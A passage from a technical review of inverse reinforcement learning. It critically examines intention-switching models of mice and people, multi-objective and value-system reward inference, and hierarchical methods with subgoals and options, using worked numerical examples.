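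Looking back two or three locations improved the predictions further. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice don't know the whole maze and rely on where they have been. But this kind of memory requires large tables. A table of all pairs of locations has 127² = 16,129 entries, and each further step back multiplies that by 127.

Ke and colleagues also analysed mice in an empty arena, using 159 sequences of behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and running. The best version had location-dependent switching, with the current behaviour treated as the location, but its rewards ignored the past, so more memory doesn't always help. They also compared its five reward functions with measurements of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in learning from reward. This is one of the few checks on inferred rewards that doesn't rely on behaviour alone. The result was mixed, with correlations of 0.40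 and 0.48 for two of the reward functions and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three.

### A recurrent network as the memory

Wenyuan Sheng, Hao Zhu and Joschka Boedecker replaced the chain with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has received so far. Their *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, repeats the following procedure:

1. At each step of a demonstration, the network takes in the state and action, updates its summary and gives each intention k a weight fₖ. The weights add up to 1.
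2. The computer multiplies each weight by the probability of the recorded action under that intention's policy, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. It trains the network to produce weights closer to these results.
4. It refits each reward function with the linear equations that Zhu and colleagues used, counting each step in proportion to its result for that intention.

Suppose the network gives water a weight of 0.7 and exploring 0.3, and the mouse then makes a turn with a probability of 0.9 under the water policy and 0.3 under the exploring policy. The products are 0.63 and 0.09, so the step belongs to the water intention with a probability of 0.63/0.72 = 0.875. The algorithm can calculate this for each step separately, without forward and backward passes, because the network's summary already covers the earlier steps. Sheng and colleagues proved that the network and the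 reward functions can then be refitted independently in each round.

Their first test was a grid in which the traveller becomes frustrated. A hidden counter c goes up by one at every barrier, and the probability of switching between heading for the goal and giving up is 0.15 × c, capped at 0.9. The counter returns to zero after a switch. A Markov chain can't represent this, because the chance of giving up depends on how many barriers the traveller has met. PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, but that of the chain from Zhu and colleagues was only slightly lower. The table shows how far each state's value under the fitted policies was from its true value, so lower is better.

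| Method | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Markov chain, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Linear equations, one reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy, one reward function | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy, one reward function | 6.61 | 6.76 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the smallest error for both intentions, but a single reward function had a smaller error for the goal. Its error for giving up was larger than PRISM's, perhaps because it mostly described the more common behaviour. With one reward function, using the linear equations instead of maximum causal entropy reduced the error for the goal from 5.32 to 2.06. Adding a second intention then raised that error slightly.

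The second test used the same 238 labyrinth sequences as Ke and colleagues. The three intentions again appeared to be seeking water, going home and exploring. PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with rewards that also depend on the previous location. PRISM therefore typically assigned each recorded move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

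I don't think this shows that PRISM predicts mice better, because the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. Including the action counts the same evidence twice, which does little harm when dividing a recording into segments, but it matters a great deal for a prediction score. Suppose drivers toss a fair coin at every junction to decide whether to turn left or right, so that no real prediction can average more than log ½ = −0.693. Suppose also that the model has a left-turning and a right-turning intention, each of which gives its own turn a probability of 0.9. A network whose input includes the turn can put all its weight on the intention that matches it. The model then scores log 0.9 = −0.105 on every turn without having predicted any of them.

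SWIRL's score doesn't have this problem, because it weights the intentions using only earlier steps. If PRISM's score uses the network's weights unchanged, some or all of its lead could come from this difference. Giving the network only the actions before the one it has to predict would show whether it does. Sheng and colleagues also didn't compare PRISM with the versions of SWIRL that look further back, which had done better in Ke and colleagues' tests.

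The third test used recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The researchers sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the segments corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off, but with five or more intentions the segments were too short to label.

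The method found these stages without any labels, which is impressive. But an operator who grasps a cup and then carries it to the sink probably wanted it there from the start. The reward function changes because the task has stages, even if her desire stays the same.

### People who change their minds about cooperating

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method of Zhu and colleagues to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, every player decides how much of her money to put into a shared pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among the players. For example, each unit contributed might pay 0.4 to each of four players. The group receives 1.6 units in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so she earns the most by contributing nothing while the others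 contribute.

Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions followed similar patterns, even if the patterns started in different rounds. They then fitted two intentions, one for cooperating and one for keeping the money. Some groups, including persistent free riders and steady cooperators, kept the same intention nearly all the time. Earlier studies had often given players who fitted no known type a label such as "confused" or "other". The researchers found that many of these players switched intention in nearly half of all rounds, and called them Switchers. Switchers made up 21.4% of all players.

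The estimated switching rates for the Switchers, between 39% and 48%, make the explanation hard to test. If someone switches with a probability of exactly one half, her intention in this round gives no information about her intention in the next. She then behaves the same as someone with a single policy who contributes a lot half the time and little the other half. At rates this close to one half, there is only a small difference between a person who keeps changing her mind and one who is erratic.

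The proportion of Switchers was 41% in games of seven rounds, 34% in games of ten, 10% in games of twenty and zero in games of thirty. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people experiment at first and settle down when they have more time. Part of the decline may come from the measurements, because one criterion for a Switcher is a low correlation between successive rounds, and estimates of that correlation tend to be too low in short series. The researchers also applied the criteria to whole groups, so a few hundred people in the shortest games counted as Switchers because their group met the criteria on average.

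They advise being patient with someone who stops cooperating, because a Switcher will often start again. This advice would be just as good if Switchers had one erratic policy.

### Planning as if the current desire will last

All of these models assume that the demonstrator never plans for a change in her own desires. For an intention z, they calculate action values as

Q_z(s, a) = r_z(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_z(s′)

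where V_z(s′) is the value of the next state *if she keeps intention z for ever*. Ashwood and colleagues do the same with drifting weights, since the values at time t use the rewards at time t for the whole future. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), which also lets the reward weights of animals vary over time, uses the same assumption when it works out rewards from behaviour.

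A demonstrator who expects her desires to change, and cares about satisfying the later ones too, would calculate

Q_z(s, a) = r_z(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Σ τ(z′ | z, s′) × V_z′(s′)

Here the value of the next state is an average over the intentions she might have when she gets there.

Suppose a hiker who isn't thirsty passes a tap. Filling her bottle takes effort, which gives a reward of −1. She has a 50% chance of being thirsty at the next stop, which has no water, and a drink there would then give a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, filling the bottle has an expected value of −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, so she usually fills it.

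A model that assumes her present intention will last can't correctly explain why she fills her bottle before she is thirsty, because a hiker who will never be thirsty has no use for water. It can give the "not thirsty" intention a reward of 3.5 for filling bottles, when the true reward is −1, or it can infer that she was already thirsty at the tap and place the switch too early. Both explanations may fit the recordings well. But on another trail with a tap at the next stop, she won't fill her bottle at the start, and a model with the false reward of 3.5 will predict that she does.

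In the labyrinth, the second kind of error would be easy to miss. Ke and colleagues found that water segments start at various places and usually end at the port. One would expect this pattern whether the mouse heads for the port because it is thirsty or before it gets thirsty. The start of the segment marks when the mouse set off for water, which may not be when it began to want water.

The assumption can also distort the size of a reward. Suppose a mouse gets one drink worth 10 and then leaves. A model that rewards only being at the port predicts that a mouse with the water intention will stay there. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.5 per step forever is also worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. The model can therefore explain the journey to the port with a reward of 0.5 and attribute the departure to a switch. This 0.5 isn't directly comparable to the reward for resting at home, which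 the mouse may really collect at every step. Rewarding only arrivals, as SWIRL can, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a planner could step out of the port and back in to collect the reward again.

The effect of planning for the next intention depends on how long intentions last and how far ahead the demonstrator looks. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Ke and colleagues used, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 36% of its value, so planning for the next intention could make a large difference if intentions last ten steps, but makes little if they usually last hundreds. Assuming that the demonstrator doesn't plan for the next intention is reasonable for a driver who can't know that a toll is about to start, but less plausible for mice that have spent hours in a maze and get thirsty regularly.

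Neither equation covers a person who foresees a change in her desires and wants to prevent it. For example, a student who wants to work may take a longer route to the library because she knows that the smell of a café on the shorter one would tempt her in. A model that omits this foresight would infer that she dislikes the street with the café. To represent her, the model would have to predict her later actions from her later desires, but evaluate the results by her present desire.

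### Using the parts in a new environment

A switching model has two parts that could transfer to new situations. The separate reward functions could predict what the demonstrator will do in a new place while she has a given intention, and the switching rule could predict when that intention will change. A switching model is potentially more useful than a library of whole demonstrations because the same few intentions can occur in a new order. For example, if the model already has reward functions for going left and going right, it doesn't need another for a driver who goes left and then right.

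Most of the fitted models couldn't be used in a new environment without changes. The labyrinth models assign separate rewards to 127 particular nodes or to the moves between them, and a different maze has different nodes. PRISM's network has the same limitation because it learns a separate representation of each state. Sheng and colleagues' linear equations determine rewards only up to potential shaping, so the fitted rewards may give wrong predictions once some of the maze's passages close, although the paper describes its reward functions as transferable to environments with different transitions.

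The switching rule can fail even when the reward functions are right. Suppose a Markov chain gives a thirsty mouse a 10% chance of switching intentions at each step. The mouse then has a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of still wanting water when it reaches a port five steps away. In a maze where the port is ten steps away, the chance falls to 35%, so the model predicts that most mice will give up before they drink. That prediction is wrong if real mice stop wanting water only once they have drunk, because switching then depends on drinking rather than on time. A rule based on a cause, such as reaching water or meeting a barrier, is more likely to work in both mazes.

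Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing transfer. In their test, the formula correctly predicted switching at a barrier that no demonstration had reached, but that barrier was in the same grid as the others and had the same effect on the traveller. The other experiments tested these models on new recordings from the environment in which the researchers had fitted them. None changed the layout of the maze, moved the water or applied the reward functions and the switching rule to a different task.

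## Several rewards weighed at the same time

In the switching models, one reward function guides each action. But a driver choosing a route usually wants to save time and fuel at the same moment, and has to trade one against the other. A multi-objective model represents these desires with a reward vector. Each component of the vector is the reward function for one desire, so every step yields a list of numbers.

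Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two routes. A short trip through the city centre has a return of −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, while a longer trip by highway has returns of −2.1 and −1.2. One route dominates another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Neither does here, because the city route is better on time and the highway route is better on fuel. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one of these to another always satisfies at least one desire less well, unless the two are equally good on every count.

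A person's weights determine which point on the front she chooses. If time counts twice as much as fuel, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway scores −5.4, so she takes the highway, the slower route, even though time has the larger weight. The weights also depend on the units. If the observer measured time in minutes instead of hours, the weight for time would have to be 60 times smaller.

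### Inferring the weights when the components are known

If the observer knows the components, each choice narrows down the weights. Let w be the weight for time and 1 − w the weight for fuel. The highway is 0.3 worse on time and 0.8 better on fuel, so it is the better choice when 0.3w is less than 0.8(1 − w), or when w is below about 0.73. If the driver takes the highway and makes no mistakes, her w must be in that range. This is standard inverse reinforcement learning with the components as features. For one person with fixed weights, a single reward function can therefore predict everything that a reward vector can.

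Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, infer the weights from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person considers two policies or trajectories with returns V₁ and V₂, which are lists with one number per objective, and picks the one she prefers. They model her choice as

P(she prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × w · (V₁ − V₂)))

The dot means multiplying each difference in returns by its weight and adding up the results. Like β in the Boltzmann policy, η sets how reliably she picks the better option. They assume her weights are fixed, the transitions are known, and the comparisons vary enough. If every pair differed only in energy use, her answers would reveal nothing about her weight on comfort.

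The paper describes its aim as recovering the hidden reward vector, but the algorithm receives that vector as an input and has to find only the weights:

1. It estimates the weights by logistic regression, repeating this on different samples of the comparisons.
2. It collects the estimates into a "reward cone", which contains all the weight vectors that lie between them.
3. It draws weight vectors at random from the cone and computes the best policy for each.
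4. It discards the dominated policies and returns the rest as an approximation of the Pareto front.

If the person has one fixed set of weights, the estimates in the cone differ only because the data are limited, so their spread is not a measure of her inner conflict. The cone shrinks as she answers more questions. An engineer who knows the reward vector could compute the whole front without asking her anything, but her comparisons show which part of the front she prefers.

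Cherukuri and Lala state that finding the weights to within ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of objectives, so halving the error would take four times as many comparisons. Their proof doesn't quite establish this. It shows that this many comparisons bring the error in the regression's loss below ε, but it bounds the error in the weights only by the square root of that, so the argument as written gives d/ε⁴. Standard theory for logistic regression does support d/ε², so the result is probably right. The last two steps could be a bigger obstacle, since the number of policies to compute grows as (1/ε)^(d − 1). With 20 objectives, which they consider the practical limit, halving ε could multiply that number by about half a million.

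The method was tested on a simulated thermostat with three temperatures, three actions and two objectives, energy and comfort. A computer generated the preferences from weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and the method's estimates averaged 0.232 and 0.768. The total error in the weights was 0.136, almost the same as the 0.139 for a single logistic regression. The cone's advantage was producing several different policies instead of one.

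Cherukuri and Lala also plot the inferred comfort weights against the energy weights, and interpret the curve as showing that people accept moderate energy savings but resist larger ones, although no people took part in the experiment. The curve probably has this shape because the method scales every weight vector to length 1, which puts all the points on a circle.

### The compromise that no weights select

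All of this assumes that people combine their desires in a weighted sum. Suppose someone can have only 10 units of food, only 10 units of water, or 4 units of each, and always takes 4 of each. All three options are on the Pareto front, but with any positive weights, at least one of the other two has a higher weighted sum, so no such weights can explain the choice.

An observer who fits a weighted sum will misread her, and how badly depends on the details of the method. If the weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and β is 0.5, the best fit gives each reward a weight of ½. The model then predicts that she will take (4, 4) only 23% of the time, less often than either extreme. Under this model, her choices of (4, 4) look like careless mistakes, and she appears to be someone who would be happy with food alone.

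The result is worse if the method allows any weights, including negative ones. Weights of −10 for both food and water fit her choices almost perfectly, because (4, 4) has the smallest total. The fitted model describes someone who dislikes food and water and has picked the option with the least of them. It would predict that she chooses no food or water if (0, 0) were also an option.

The problem disappears if she may choose between the extremes by tossing a coin and cares only about averages. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that weighted sums reach the entire Pareto front in finite decision processes that allow random policies. But if she cares about what she gets today, the compromise makes sense, because the coin toss would leave her with nothing to eat or nothing to drink.

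Other combining rules can select (4, 4). One chooses the outcome whose smaller amount is largest. Another requires at least 3 units of each and then takes the largest total. Both rules explain her behaviour equally well, but if (9, 3.5) becomes available, the first still selects (4, 4) while the second selects the new option. The observer therefore has to find choices that distinguish the possible rules before he can trust any weights or thresholds inferred under one of them.

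Strict priorities can be similarly difficult to represent with one reward function. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method for finding an ordered list of reward functions, in which later ones only break ties. The method finds the list that represents the recorded preferences as accurately as possible and does not require an exact fit.

A finite set of choices can't show that a priority is strict. Suppose a driver has given up as much as 20 minutes to reduce her risk of an accident by one unit. A strict priority for safety explains this, but so does any weighted sum in which avoiding one unit of risk is worth more than 20 minutes. If a new road is one unit safer but takes three hours longer, a driver with a strict priority takes it, while one who would give up at most 30 minutes per unit does not.

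Priorities are easier to plan with than limits on expected returns. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that, under strict priorities, there is always a policy that ignores the past and is optimal from every starting state, as with a single reward function. Under a limit such as a budget, a person may need to act differently in the same state depending on where she started, and an observer who sees only the state would think she was being inconsistent.

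### When the components are unknown too

Inferring the components as well as the weights is much harder. From one person's behaviour, an observer can learn at most her total reward, because every way of dividing that total into parts predicts the same behaviour. For example, if the café visit is worth 2 for the coffee and 1 for the company, the observer can learn at most that it is worth 3.

People who share the same components but weigh them differently provide more information. Suppose one person gives food a weight of 0.8 and water 0.2, and another has the opposite weights. An observer who learned both total rewards exactly could explain them by food and water, but could also treat each person's total reward as a component, with each person putting all the weight on their own.

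A third person who cares only about food would rule out that explanation if weights can't be negative, because her reward equals 4/3 of the first taste minus 1/3 of the second. Demonstrators with extreme weights are therefore the most informative. But even they don't identify the true components with certainty, because those could be more extreme than anyone's taste. For instance, one component might be "food, minus a little water", and the person who seems to want only food would then also have a small weight on water.

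Drago and colleagues studied whether a richer kind of answer would help. A person compares two trajectories and can say that she prefers the first, prefers the second, finds them equally good, or finds them incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefers the first | Half the sum of the differences in utility |
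| Prefers the second | Minus half that sum |
| Equally good | A constant, α |
| Incomparable | γ × the spread of the differences, plus a constant, β |

The spread is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of objectives. β here is unrelated to the Boltzmann policy. Take two objectives with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first trajectory is better by 2 on both objectives, she prefers it with probability 73%. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, she calls the trajectories incomparable with probability 82%.

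Enough varied comparisons provably identify the sum of the utilities, whatever the number of objectives. With two objectives, the comparisons also identify each one, but not which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict exactly the same answers to the comparisons.

The model uses only the sum and spread of the differences between two trajectories across the objectives. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 3 on the first of three objectives and equal on the rest, so the differences are (3, 0, 0). Replacing each objective with twice the average of the three, minus the original, changes the differences to (−1, 2, 2), which have the same sum and spread. No answer can therefore show which description is right, even though one trajectory dominates the other in the first and the objectives conflict in the second.

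This result applies to only one model. A model in which people say "incomparable" only when some objective really gets worse could distinguish the two descriptions. Drago and colleagues conjecture that, under any model, four kinds of answer can identify only a limited number of objectives. They also proved that, with two or more objectives, no model with the basic properties they require gives a convex fitting problem, where every local optimum is also the best solution. An algorithm can therefore get stuck at a worse solution, as expectation-maximisation often does.

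The problem is easier if the observer knows some of the components. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, considered a machine that must collect points in *Pac-Man* while respecting unwritten rules. It observes the points directly and learns the rules from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. It learns one policy for the points and one for the rules, and a third program chooses which to follow at each step. This makes it easy to see which objective determines each action. But the machine can miss a good compromise, because neither policy may choose an action that is second best for both objectives.

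### Asking about each value separately

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid most of the ambiguity by collecting extra information about each component. They call the components values, such as comfort or efficiency, and they call the way a person weighs them that person's value system. They assume that the list of values is known, that everyone agrees on what each value means, and that people differ only in their weights, which are never negative.

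The method first learns one reward function per value. For each value, experts compare pairs of trajectories and indicate how much better one is than the other. A ranking alone wouldn't be enough, because the rewards are later added together. If an observer knows only that the highway uses less fuel, he can't tell whether the saving makes up for the extra time. The second stage keeps these reward functions fixed and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer from each person's behaviour how much weight she gives each value.

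One of the two tests was a simulated fire in a tall building, with 1,200 states and two values. "Professionalism" favours following good practice, and "proximity" favours saving lives above all else. The method recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it found 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. The simulated drivers weighed sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (time). The learned reward functions for these three values were nearly exact, and the fitted drivers took the same routes as the original drivers, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were wrong. The last column shows how often the fitted driver and the original driver agreed on which of two random trajectories was better.

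| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Inferred weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so drivers who want speed choose much the same roads as drivers who want to save fuel. The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel, but the method gives fuel a weight of 0.148. This doesn't change her routes in Shanghai. But it would matter if a new road saved her one unit of time, used four more units of fuel and was equally comfortable. The new road would score 0.67 higher than her current route under her true weights, but 0.145 lower under the inferred weights (0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145).

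The experiments also used unusually good data. The comparisons contained no errors, there were thousands of them for each value, and the second stage used the drivers' exact policies instead of a limited number of recorded trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions. Their assumption that people mean the same thing by each value could also be wrong, since some people understand fairness as an equal division of work and others as a balance of give and take.

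### One person in conflict or several who disagree

The mathematics of reward vectors is the same whether the components conflict within one person or between people. Drago and colleagues point out that objectives can be substituted for people, and dominance for unanimity. The method for strict priorities accepts contradictory preferences from either an inconsistent person or a divided population.

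The same choices can come from people who each weigh several rewards or from groups who each want only one, and the two cases lead to different predictions. Suppose half of all recorded choices are (10, 0), meaning 10 units of food and no water, and half are (0, 10). The choices could come from people who weigh food and water equally and are indifferent between the two options, or from two groups, one that wants only food and one that wants only water. If (6, 6) becomes available, people with equal weights of one half will prefer it, because it scores 6 and the other options score 5. Members of the two groups will keep their original choice, which gives them 10 units of what they want instead of 6. Recording who made each choice would help distinguish the cases, since someone with equal weights should vary her choices between (10, 0) and (0, 10), while a member of either group should always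 choose the same one.

Multi-objective constraint inference is designed for people whose preferences differ. Shah and colleagues tested it on travellers who prefer grass or rocks. The method groups the travellers' paths using expectation-maximisation and assumes that all travellers face the same hard constraints, which are squares that nobody may enter.

To find the forbidden squares, the method uses the maximum-entropy model, in which the probabilities of all permitted paths add up to 1. Forbidding a square that no observed path visits rules out some paths, so every observed path becomes more probable. In each round, the method forbids the unvisited square whose removal most increases the log-likelihood of the observed paths. It stops when the average gain per path falls below a threshold, with a suggested value between 0.01 and 2.

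The method may forbid a harmless square that went unvisited by chance. Suppose ten paths are equally good and four of them cross a dry square. If the recorded paths all avoid that square, forbidding it raises the probability of each from 1/10 to 1/6, a gain of 0.51 in log-likelihood. With a threshold of 0.05, as in one of the paper's experiments, the method would forbid the square. The average gain is the same for one recorded path as for twenty, although a single traveller would miss the square 60% of the time and twenty would all miss it only about once in 27,000 times. In the paper's example, the method found the water but also forbade several harmless squares.

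On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of traveller. This improvement probably doesn't come from separating the travellers' tastes, because in the test that compared one reward function with two, the error was also 0.027 with one, and 0.023 with two. The method can't represent a soft limit, such as a speed limit that drivers occasionally exceed.

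### New weights for a new task

Separate reward components can be reused. With one component for collisions and one for leaving the road, a reward vector can use the weights (1, 0) to represent the Nasty driver, which the library of whole driving styles could not represent. To fit a new driver, the observer has to infer only the two weights, and an engineer who wants a different balance can set them directly.

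This works if the new task involves the same components, measured on the same scales. Weights for time, fuel and comfort can't predict how a driver will respond to a toll, unless the observer also knows how much money is worth to her relative to one of them. The components also have to describe something that exists in the new environment. In the method of Shah and colleagues, the weights for grass and rocks would apply to any map with the same terrain, but the forbidden squares are particular places on the old map. A traveller on a new map would have to learn again which squares are forbidden, unless someone had noticed that all the truly forbidden squares on the old map were water.

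## Hierarchical models with subgoals and ready-made routines

Each component of a reward vector represents something the demonstrator wants. Many tasks also include steps that matter only because they lead to something else, such as grasping a cup to carry it to the sink.

Researchers use the name "hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning" for two quite different ways of modelling such parts. One divides the reward into subgoals, which are intermediate conditions that the demonstrator has to reach on the way to completing a task. The other keeps a single reward function and puts the hierarchy into her planning, so that she chooses between ready-made routines such as "drive to work" instead of deciding every turn separately. (Zhu and colleagues also call their method hierarchical, but it is a switching model.)

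### Finding subgoals in the movement

A robot that gets a reward only for completing a long task learns slowly, because it hardly ever succeeds by accident. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, tried to extract intermediate rewards from a handful of demonstrations. They assume that the task is a sequence of unknown subgoals, and that the robot succeeds when it has reached all of them in order. The method has five steps:

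1. It describes each moment of a demonstration by features, such as a car's position and angle, and slides a short window along the recording.
2. It groups the windows in which the features change according to the same linear rule. A Dirichlet process, the prior that Choi and Kim used, sets the number of groups. A transition is a moment when the demonstration passes from one group to another.
3. It clusters the transitions from all the demonstrations by where and when they happen. Each cluster marks out a region, which becomes a subgoal.
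4. It extends the state with a record v, which has one entry per subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches that subgoal, but only if it has already reached the one before.
5. It applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the extended state.

The fitted reward is

r(s, a, v) = θ · f(s, a) + ω · v

where f lists the ordinary features, and θ and ω are weights. Once the robot has reached the first subgoal, it collects that subgoal's weight at every later step, so it has a reason to get there early. Krishnan and colleagues call the rewards for a given v "local". In this formula, though, the ordinary features have the same weights at every stage, and only the subgoals that still offer a bonus change.

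A small grid shows why the record is necessary. The robot has to visit a place marked 0 and then a place marked 1, with a narrow passage between them. In the passage, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to 0, which its position doesn't show. The robot learned the right behaviour from five demonstrations when it had the record, but never learned it without the record.

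Because the order is fixed, ten subgoals allow only eleven possible records, from "none reached" to "all reached". *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) allows a person's unstated subgoals to come in any order, so ten subgoals require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of each state. Its method identifies the person's subgoals partly by asking her.

A common reason for splitting up demonstrations like this, given in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025), is that a single reward function may be unable to represent a complex task. That is true of the passage if the state is only the robot's position, but HIRL itself uses a single reward function on an extended state.

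### Parallel parking

In the main test, a simulated car had to park between two obstacles within 200 time steps, with occasional random errors in its steering. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it to the right angle before reversing. A car trained on rewards based on these subgoals reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer time steps than one trained on maximum-entropy rewards without subgoals. After 1,250 attempts, the car with subgoals had a 93% success rate, compared with 60% for the other.

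The difference was larger when the car couldn't observe its own speed. After 2,000 attempts, it succeeded 86% of the time with HIRL and less than 10% of the time with the ordinary method. The next table gives the highest average reward each method reached during training, where a successful attempt earns 1.

| Source of the reward | Speed visible | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 0.911 | 0.311 |
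| Maximum entropy, no subgoals | 0.950 | 0.444 |
| Rewards at the subgoals, no inverse reinforcement learning | 0.991 | 0.934 |
| HIRL | 0.965 | 0.958 |

Simply placing rewards at the subgoals eventually worked almost as well as HIRL, so finding the subgoals seems to account for most of the improvement in the best result. Inferring weights mainly made learning faster. When the speed was hidden, HIRL collected a total reward of 334 over training, compared with 123 for rewards at the subgoals.

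Krishnan and colleagues also built a counterexample, a maze with only one path to the exit. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning already reveals that path, and adding subgoals slowed learning by 60%.

HIRL assumes that important events show up as changes in movement. This is reasonable for a car that stops and reverses, but a robot arm can change direction many times without achieving anything. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in the objects instead. The method learns from videos that don't record the robot's actions. It represents each frame as a graph of the objects, excluding the robot, and the distances between them, and scores each scene by how close it is to the final scenes of the demonstrations. When a shoe goes into a box, for instance, the score rises sharply. Sharp rises like this mark the ends of subtasks. The method then fits a separate reward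 function and trains a separate policy for each subtask, and a controller runs the policies in order.

The average success rate across four long simulated tasks was 74.4%. This was about 35 percentage points above the best competing method that learned its reward or used language, and 25 points above a carefully hand-written reward with access to extra information. Other recent methods get the subtasks from people. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), human annotators marked the subtasks in furniture assembly, and pre-written code marked them in a set of simulated tasks.

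*Subgoals as Compass* (2026) defines the reward for a long task as a weighted sum of indicators, each of which is 1 when the current observation shows that a particular subgoal is complete. This is again a single reward function. It doesn't need a record of the past if the observation shows what the robot has already done, for example when a drawer it opened stays open.

### A driver with a familiar detour

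In the second kind of hierarchical model, the basic unit is the option, a routine that a planner can choose as if it were one action. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "drive to work" might start anywhere in town, follow the usual roads and stop at the office. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, describes how reinforcement learning has used options since the 1990s to help machines plan over long periods.

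Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use options to model human shortcuts in planning. Someone crossing a city may consider only walking and taking a taxi, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster. If she takes a taxi, an observer shouldn't conclude that she loves taxis. In their running example, a driver's destination is just before her workplace. She knows the way to work, so she drives there first and then turns back.

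In their model, she chooses among options, including single moves, by a Boltzmann policy. Suppose the direct way home takes 8 moves and the way past her workplace takes 9, of which the first 8 are the familiar drive to work. Each move has a reward of −1. If she decides each move separately, her mistakes lower the average reward to −1.25 per move of the route, but she makes none on the drive to work. There is no discounting, and β is 1.

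| How she gets home | Expected return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, deciding each move | −10 | 29% |
| Past work, deciding each move | −11.25 | 8% |
| Past work, using the routine | −9.25 | 62% |

She goes past her workplace about 71% of the time, although she gets no reward from passing it. A flat model, which has no routines, gives that route a probability of only 22%. If she takes it five days in a row, the flat model has to be supplemented with another explanation, such as a reward of 3 for passing the workplace. Adding that reward makes her five drives about 800 times as probable under the flat model, but only about five times as probable under a model that includes the routine. A modest prior belief that people don't enjoy driving past their workplaces would cancel out the smaller increase.

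A switching model could explain the same drives as an intention to go to work followed by an intention to go home. A satnav would help tell these explanations apart. If it removed the mistakes from both routes, a driver with no special liking for her workplace would take the direct route 73% of the time, because its return is −8 and the return of the route past her workplace is −9. A driver who gains 3 from passing her workplace would take the direct route only 12% of the time.

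### Adding up the unseen choices

The observer sees moves, not options, so he can't tell whether the driver used her routine or decided on the same moves one by one. The model therefore adds up every way in which she could have produced the recording, just as the 71% above is the sum of 62% and 8%, before rounding. For a recorded sequence of actions T and a reward function θ,

P(T | θ) = Σ P(T | O) × P(O | θ)

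The sum runs over all option sequences O that could have produced T. P(O | θ) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the options in the sequence. P(T | O) is the probability that those options produce exactly the recorded actions, which can be less than 1 if a routine involves randomness. Multiplying the sum by a prior over reward functions and rescaling gives the posterior, as in the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir.

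Cundy and Filan list the option sequences one by one, and the list can become very long. If a recording passes m landmarks and the driver could have started the routine for each from any of n places, there are nᵐ sequences. With four places, five landmarks give 1,024 sequences and ten give more than a million. They considered dropping improbable sequences early, but this is risky unless one trusts the model to identify them correctly.

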